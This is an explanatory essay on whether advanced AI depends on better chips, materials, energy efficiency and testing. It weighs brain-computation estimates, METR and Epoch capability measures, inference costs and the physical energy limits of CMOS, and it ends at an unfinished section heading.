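# Hardware and engineering prerequisites for advanced AI: materials, compute efficiency, miniaturisation and testing

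## What it means to say that advanced AI needs better hardware first

What an AI system can do depends partly on how much computation its owners can afford. Some engineers and commentators infer that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, will not be possible until the underlying technology improves a great deal. In its general form, the claim is that advanced AI requires a major advance in each of four fields: chip materials, computing efficiency, component miniaturisation and software testing.

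People disagree widely about how far advanced AI depends on better hardware. In *Seven Hardware Advances We Need to Enable the AI Revolution*, Pottier, a director of innovation at the processor designer Arm, cites an estimate by Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, that AI could use up to 25% of the world's electricity without breakthroughs in processors, software, materials science, system design and networking. However, he is writing about "pervasive AI", which is cheap and energy-efficient enough to go everywhere, and he grants that a good portion of the core technology already exists. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making neural networks run more efficiently, goes much further, arguing that human-level AI will not come, partly because AI processors have nearly stopped improving. By contrast, the online essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements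 for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 is enough to run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. That estimate assumes that somebody already knows the right algorithm and has spent a few years refining it.

Nobody can settle such a dispute without specifying the capability, the price and the size of the machine, which requires defining some terms.

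### What the hardware does

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. An AI processor, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), uses its transistors mostly to multiply and add long rows of numbers. Many of those numbers are an AI model's parameters, the adjustable values that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters from data. Inference is running the trained model each time somebody uses it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

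A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. These quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that uses each one once per token, with one multiplication and one addition, needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. A processor that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle produce 5,000 tokens a second. But it must first fetch the parameters from memory, and the space they take up depends on their precision, the number of bits used to store each one. They fill 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, 100 at 8 bits and 50 at 4 bits. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read or write this data. With a bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes per second, it can read the 8-bit parameters 50 times a second, so a single user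 gets at most 50 tokens a second, a hundredth of the rate the arithmetic units allow. Operators recover much of the lost output by serving many users each time the processor reads the parameters.

Energy is measured in joules, and a watt is one joule per second. If the same processor draws 1,000 watts, its energy efficiency is 10^12 FLOP per joule at 8-bit precision. An efficiency figure means little without the precision, because arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy.

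### When an advance is a prerequisite

Strictly, a hardware advance is a prerequisite for a capability only if nobody can reach that capability without it. Most hardware improvements instead make a capability cheaper or bring it forward by some years. That can matter enormously to an investor, but it does not make the improvement necessary.

The claim that advanced AI first needs a given hardware advance fails if the technology has already passed the required threshold, or if something else can do the same job. For example, more ordinary chips might replace better ones, or a better algorithm might replace a faster chip. Checking whether such a replacement exists is the substitution test, and many people make confident statements about what AI "needs" without applying it.

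*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* uses video games to illustrate how hardware requirements depend on the fidelity demanded. The 1990 Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour perfectly in software struggled to make the copy run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people were playing the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that were imperfect but good enough, with patches for particular titles. Giving up perfect fidelity therefore reduced the clock speed needed by a factor of about 120. Anyone who assumed in 1995 that emulation requires an exact copy would have concluded that it had to wait for gigahertz chips.

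The analogy is limited because programmers could see which details of the console the games did not depend on, whereas nobody has a comparable list for human thought. The essay applies the same reasoning to brains and reduces its estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, a number it explicitly leaves unjustified. The example therefore shows that a software substitute can reduce hardware requirements by orders of magnitude, but not how large the reduction could be for AI.

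### Four thresholds

Whether a substitute will do also depends on what the machine is for. Ten thousand extra chips are a fine answer in a data centre and no answer at all inside a hearing aid. Four thresholds keep the cases apart:

- Existence: the capability is possible at any cost.
- Affordability: it is cheap enough to use widely.
- Compactness: it fits in a small device or a robot.
- Reliability: somebody has shown that it fails rarely enough for the job.

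Mobile telephones existed decades before they were small and cheap enough for most people to use. In 1946 the Bell telephone companies opened a service for cars in St. Louis, but the equipment weighed tens of kilograms and the system could carry only a few calls at once across the whole city. A phone that fitted in the hand went on sale in the early 1980s for nearly $4,000, and ordinary people bought them in large numbers only in the late 1990s. How reliable the phones needed to be depended on the user, since a dropped call is a nuisance to most people but a danger to an ambulance crew. Engineers eased the shortage of radio channels largely by dividing cities into small cells and reusing the same frequencies in many of them, which changed the layout of the network more than its components.

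Pottier argues that new hardware is needed to make advanced AI affordable and compact, while Dettmers argues that it is needed for advanced AI to exist at all. The record of 2026 is therefore most directly relevant to Dettmers's argument.

### What AI could do in late 2026

The leading models of 2026 ran in data centres on conventional silicon chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology used in almost all digital electronics. Their makers did not have to wait for the brain-like chips, printed plastic processors or cryogenic computing on Pottier's list.

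The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

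p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

with a and b fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the t at which a = b·log t. The number measures how hard a task is; the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Nor does 50% mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

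Horizons then grew faster than METR could build tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Any larger figure from the suite therefore shows only that the horizon is long.

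Outside analysts have since tested the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagated the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, so the straight line on the chart shows real progress but not steps of equal difficulty.

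In November 2026 METR published a revised measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but work that calls for judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

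A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score and gives the harder ones more weight. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without that feature is 6 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, shows 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023.

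Scores rose most steeply in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, as recently as early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's FrontierMath collection of very hard problems. Claude Fable 5 then reached 88% on a second version of the tier. OpenAI claims 98% for its own model in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

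AI has already crossed the existence threshold for expert-level mathematics and for software tasks that take several hours, so future chips cannot be a prerequisite for either. The same has not been shown for advanced AI as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

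The pattern of successes suggests that much of the remaining gap is not a hardware gap. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration lies mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can therefore train on the result. The failures in judgement that METR reports fit the same pattern. Some evidence on what speeds up progress comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it credited most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

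This is a partial success for the substitution test. Training computation growing at its old pace could still account for the old rate of progress, so only the extra speed needs another explanation, and that explanation is disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the extra speed.

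### What the scores leave open

None of the three measures includes a task that needs hands. Robots are tested separately, with uneven results. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, as PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Compactness is an equally open question, because a model's score in a data centre does not show that the same model would fit in a device.

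Agents look much less reliable than the headline time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. Naam estimates the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was around four hours.

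Some of that difference comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee may do the same job far faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with success criteria that a program can score. Naam's figures are still better evidence of present usefulness, because they come from work that somebody wanted done.

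Affordability is the hardest to judge because prices change so quickly. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output for Claude Fable 5.2. Days later, OpenAI claimed a higher score on a test of professional work at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task, as IBTimes UK reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI made the comparison itself, with Fable set to maximum effort. Even so, a twentyfold gap within one month is presumably due more to model design, settings and profit margins than to chips. Heavy use remains expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year.

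## How much computation human-level performance needs

To estimate how much computation an AI would need to do everything a skilled person can do, most people start with the human brain, because it is the only working example. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The bottom of that range is within reach of a laptop, and the top exceeds all the computing power on Earth. Much of the gap arises because some estimates are for copying a brain and others are for doing the work a brain does.

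### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares this to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. His figures are likewise estimates of how much computation should be enough, not of the minimum needed or of what the brain "computes".

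He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's signals and asks how much arithmetic it takes to model each one. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

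A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to compute a spike's effect on the receiving neuron. Allowing up to 100 FLOP for complications gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Divided among the neurons, this allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits in the overall range too. He expects the brain's other signals, many of them chemical, to add little because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to performance.

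The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output more faithfully gives 10^16 to 10^20.

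Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. In his middle case, he assumes that matching human quality takes 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, and he calls the inputs "very made-up".

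Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7×10^21 ordinary FLOP/s, or about 10^19 if its multiplier circuits worked like present ones. This does not strictly cap the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain need not do anything resembling a FLOP, and a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. He still thinks it unlikely that the true requirement is higher, partly because several experts were confident that it is far lower.

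The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move data. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but doesn't vouch for either. Paul Christiano, who advised him, loosely estimated that communication within the brain is no better than within a V100, a GPU from 2017, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts counted how many links a machine can follow per second through a large network, treating each spike across a synapse as one link. Supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link per second, and the same ratio in the brain would imply 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

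Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for human-level performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10^21. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. Estimates from the different methods overlap around 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but each method depends on a conversion factor that nobody has measured, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

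### Enough hardware but no program

Computers had already passed Carlsmith's figure when he published it. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4×10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of his mechanistic range. Ten V100s, at about $10,000 each, had a combined peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody could use either setup to do a skilled person's job, because nobody had the necessary software. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would suffice given the right software, which he thinks could be extremely hard to create.

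Raw computation helps little without that knowledge. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, biologists have mapped all the connections between them, and a laptop can easily run a simple model of them. Yet *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that after ten years the OpenWorm project still could not make its simulated worm crawl or eat. A wiring diagram does not show what each neuron does with its inputs, and Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists cannot reliably measure this in a behaving animal.

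Machine learning can avoid this problem, because training uses computation and data to produce programs that nobody could write by hand. But training a program takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A machine that could run advanced AI might therefore have far too little computing power to train it.

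Memory is a separate constraint. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so his FLOP/s figures alone are not enough to identify which real computer would suffice.

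### Why copying a brain costs more than matching it

The best-known higher figures come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (simulating an entire brain on a computer). AI Impacts reproduces their estimates for the three levels of detail that their workshop's participants found most plausible.

| Level of emulation | What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
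|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires and how that affects its neighbours | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | The small molecules involved in each cell's chemistry | 10^25 |

Emulating a brain takes more computation than matching its performance because the emulator must reproduce the brain's machinery as well as its results. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes makes this point with a Super Nintendo comparison and with the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor's own multiplier takes a few clock cycles. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and having it multiply the numbers gives the same answer, but is slower by orders of magnitude.

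The figures of 10^22 and 10^25 estimate the computation needed to copy a brain without fully understanding how it thinks, which means simulating every detail that might matter. Someone who did understand it could leave out most of the brain's chemistry, just as a programmer who understands multiplication doesn't need to simulate a calculator's circuits. The figures would be requirements for advanced AI only if emulation were the only way to build it, and the language models of 2026 reached their abilities without emulating a brain.

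The engineer Eric Drexler tried to estimate the brain's capacity without relying on how the brain works. He compared what AI systems do on narrow tasks with what the brain does on similar ones, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. As with Carlsmith's visual cortex estimate, the result depends on how similar the tasks are.

### Byrnes's case for a single graphics card

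Byrnes bases his gaming-PC estimate on Carlsmith's mechanistic method, but chooses low values. He uses 10^14 synapses because the higher count comes from treating all neurons like the heavily connected cells of the cortex. With average firing rates near 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then applies an unjustified 100-fold reduction for writing an efficient program instead of simulating neurons. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 graphics card in his example performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

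Byrnes's argument about memory is less secure. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge that a language model also has, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his headline probabilities, but the correction seems to matter more than he allows. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and reading 100 gigabytes would take a tenth of a second even at its full speed. He can reply that a program need not consult every memory for every thought, which is plausible but depends on an algorithm that nobody has.

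A commenter on the essay objected that GPUs reach their advertised speed only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. The commenter estimated that running a brain-sized network on GPUs would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, and that the memory traffic alone would occupy about 100 of them. Byrnes doubts that the brain gets so much more thinking out of each operation. He estimates that the language model GPT-3 uses roughly 3×10^11 FLOP for something like one thought, while the brain's language areas use roughly 3×10^12. This comparison cannot settle the question, because how much thinking each of them does is itself disputed.

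Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. The first human-level systems could then need thousands of times more hardware than he estimates, even if he is right about what is possible in the long run.

### What an hour would cost

The cost of running an AI follows from a simple formula:

cost per hour = (FLOP/s required ÷ useful FLOP/s per processor) × hourly rent per processor.

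Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimates on Nvidia's H100, an AI processor that can do up to 4×10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision under ideal conditions. They assume it does about 10^15 in practice. The lowest rental price they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, and they assume $2.50 for very large orders. Rents have changed since then and newer processors do more work per hour, but every cost below is proportional to the price per operation.

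| FLOP/s required | Whose figure | H100s | Cost per hour at $2.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 1 | $2.50 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom's simplest emulation | 1,000 | $2,500 |
| 10^21 | Upper figure of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1,000,000 | $2.5 million |

At the first figure, advanced AI would be cheaper to run than almost any professional is to employ, while at the last, a single copy would need a million processors. Neither figure rules out building advanced AI, but of the two, only the first would make it affordable to run.

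Today's language models use much less computation than any of these. At 50 tokens a second, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier needs

2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s,

which is a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure and a hundredth of what one H100 can usefully do. The arithmetic alone would cost 2.5 cents an hour. Serving one user in isolation would cost more because of the memory bottleneck.

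AI companies rarely disclose how large their models are, but prices put a rough upper limit on how much computation the models use. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. If it writes 50 tokens a second, an hour's output costs $7.20, enough to rent about three H100s for that hour. Unless Anthropic sells at a loss, the model uses at most about 3×10^15 FLOP/s while writing, or perhaps 10^16 if Anthropic's computation costs several times less than the rental price.

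### The ten-step forecast

The most detailed case that hardware will hold AI back comes from Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI after a doctorate in applied physics. They entered their paper in a contest that asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly the cost of human labour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require large-scale deployment. This is a much higher bar than AGI merely existing, which they think is possible and likely to happen eventually.

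They divide the outcome into ten events, estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply.

| Event by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running a human-equivalent AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
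| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not block it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The second step is included because people take decades to learn skilled work by doing it. An AI that had to learn at the same pace could not be ready by 2043, even if suitable hardware appeared in the 2030s. Developers would need a faster way to train it, such as realistic simulations or many copies learning in parallel.

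The 16% is the lowest number in the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, about five orders of magnitude above the usual low estimates. They attribute three of those orders to the complexity of single neurons. David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one cortical neuron. They attribute the other two orders to timing. A neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, so they argue that it is continually computing whether to fire, even though it rarely does.

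At the rental price they assume, a brain's worth of computation would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Getting below $25 an hour, with money left for training and a robot body, means cutting that cost by about five orders of magnitude. They expect better hardware to provide one or two of those orders of magnitude by 2043. The rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain, and they are more than 99% sure that any AGI that matches human cost by 2043 would depend on such a reduction.

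They are much less sure how much computation AGI needs. They divide the possibilities into ten bands, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more, and give each a 10% chance. Under their hardware forecast, AGI is almost certain to meet the cost target if it needs 10^16 FLOP/s or less. The chance is 48% at 10^17, 8% at 10^18, 2% at 10^19, and practically zero above that. Averaging over all ten bands gives the overall figure of about 16%, and the lowest band alone contributes nearly 10 points of it. The 16% therefore mostly reflects their guess about how much computation AGI needs, rather than their forecast about chips.

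### Objections to the forecast

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if each one fully accounts for the steps before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know this, and they concede that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. They say they adjusted for it by assuming, for instance, that a world close to AGI builds chip factories faster but also runs a higher risk of war. Doing this thoroughly for all ten steps is difficult, and modest errors in the same direction compound. Raising the probability of every step from 80% to 90% would raise the product from 11% to 35%.

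Their fifth step shows how hard the adjustment is. Most of the 16% comes from cases in which AGI needs 10^16 FLOP/s or less. In those cases, by their own figures, running enough AI to do a tenth of the world's work on hardware 100 times better than the H100 would take about 300,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Over five years that is 60,000 a year, three times their estimate of what Nvidia was using in early 2023. The probability of a tripling in fifteen years should be much higher than 46%. Training might need far more wafers, up to a billion in their highest estimate, but AI that needs less compute to run also tends to need less to train, so training should mostly take fewer wafers in these cases.

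A more basic objection to the brain anchor is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat Carlsmith's range as an estimate of the computation the brain performs, whereas he was estimating a budget sufficient for the brain's tasks. Even if predicting everything a neuron does takes a network of 1,000 units, reproducing what the neuron contributes to thought may take less. Carlsmith had considered the same neuron study, which could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and treated it as a reason his range might be too low. In correcting for timing, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also overlook that his budget already includes up to a million FLOP/s for determining each neuron's firing.

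Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AI may not need to match the brain operation for operation. An AI that answers telephones doesn't need a sense of smell, for example, and language models work with words, which already condense information about the world. But they also argue that early designs are usually clumsy and that engineers have struggled to equal other products of evolution, such as muscle. Their ten equal bands reflect this uncertainty but are centred on the brain estimate. If that centre is three orders of magnitude too high, the chance of meeting the cost target is far above 16%.

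### How the forecast looks in 2026

Evidence from the past three years favours the low bands, at least for work done on a computer. Judging by their prices, some of the best mathematical problem-solvers now run on about 10^16 FLOP/s or less. Better hardware can explain only a little of this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computation per dollar was improving by about 27% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.3 between May 2023 and late 2026. That is less than half an order of magnitude, and they thought five were necessary. The low cost comes mainly from programs that do expert work with far less than 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the route they considered almost certain if cheap AGI came at all.

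However, these systems still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and the cost of a whole job cannot be inferred from a cheap system that does part of it. Heavy use is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day, twelve times the $25 threshold, and it pays for an assistant rather than a replacement. At the H100 rent assumed above, $300 an hour buys about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the lower brain estimate. If the missing abilities need a thousand times more computation than that, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will have been right about the cost.

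Changing the 16% to 100% raises their final estimate only from 0.4% to 2.5%, because the other nine steps remain. For cognitive work alone, the robot step is unnecessary, and removing it brings the figure to 4.2%. The learning step has also become easier in programming and mathematics, where developers can run many automatically checked attempts in parallel. Setting that step to 100% would bring the total to about 10%, but weak results on tasks that call for judgement are a reason not to do so yet.

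## Energy per operation and its physical limits

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The price of that electricity sets a minimum cost for running AI, however cheap the chips become, and the amount used limits what a battery-powered machine can do. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one AI processor draws 700 or more. Conventional chips would have to be close to their limits, and the extra electricity too expensive, for this gap to mean that advanced AI must wait for far more efficient hardware, as people often conclude.

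### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip represents a 1 or a 0 as a high or low voltage on a wire. To raise the voltage, it pushes electric charge onto the wire and onto the control terminals, or gates, of the transistors at the far end. The charge that the wire and gates hold per volt is their capacitance, C. Charging them to a voltage V from a fixed-voltage supply takes CV² joules. Half of this energy turns to heat during charging, and the other half turns to heat when the chip lets the charge drain away.

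Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 0.7 volts, a one-millimetre wire therefore uses about 0.1 picojoules (pJ, 10^−12 joules) each time it charges and discharges. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has stayed about the same since at least 2007. Wires have therefore taken a growing share of the energy, and Ho and colleagues think they now probably account for most of the switching energy. Fetching data from outside the chip takes even more energy, about 5 pJ per bit, compared with roughly 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation.

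Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Older flat transistors each leaked about 10 billionths of an ampere. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with 80 billion of these transistors, as many as Nvidia's H100 has, would lose 520 watts to leakage, most of the H100's 700-watt limit. Manufacturers reduced the leakage in the 2010s by adopting FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and blocks the current better. At the leakage one group measured in FinFETs, a chip with as many transistors would lose about a hundredth of a watt.

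Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut the energy by three quarters. But the voltage has been stuck near 0.7 volts because of how transistors block current. The gate raises or lowers an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it anyway. At room temperature, reducing the current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts at the gate, however small the transistor is. A swing of 300 millivolts can therefore make the "on" current at most 100,000 times the "off" current. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for switching at all, the ratio would be only about four.

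Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, including 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 to deliver enough current. Lower voltages also slow the transistors, so they leak for longer during each operation. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, conclude that voltage reductions have effectively stopped. The energy per switch still falls with each generation of chips, but only because the capacitance falls.

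### Landauer's limit

Carlsmith's limit method used the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived from thermodynamics. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after somebody erases it, it has one. Its entropy, a measure of how many states are possible, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that requires an amount of heat equal to T times the entropy gained:

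E ≥ kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature.

A practical bit needs much more energy than Landauer's limit, because heat can flip it. If E is the height of the energy barrier that protects the bit, the chance of an error at each switch is roughly e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's limit this is one half, so the bit holds no information. Even at 40 kT, a chip with 80 billion transistors would make dozens of errors a second if a tenth of them switched two billion times a second. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable digital logic at about 100 kT.

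| Event | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, in theory | 0.0029 aJ | 1 |
| Switching one transistor reliably, in theory | 0.4 aJ | about 140 |
| Switching one of today's best transistors | 30–50 aJ | 10,000–17,000 |
| One digital multiplication and addition, logic only | 0.1–5 pJ | 35 million–1.7 billion |

Today's transistors use about 100 times the reliable minimum because each switch moves nearly 300 electrons through roughly 0.7 volts. The energy jumps again in the last row because a multiplication and addition takes thousands of switching events and also uses energy in the wires between transistors. The waste is smaller than it appears in that row, because any such calculation on an ordinary chip has to erase many bits.

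### How efficient conventional chips could become

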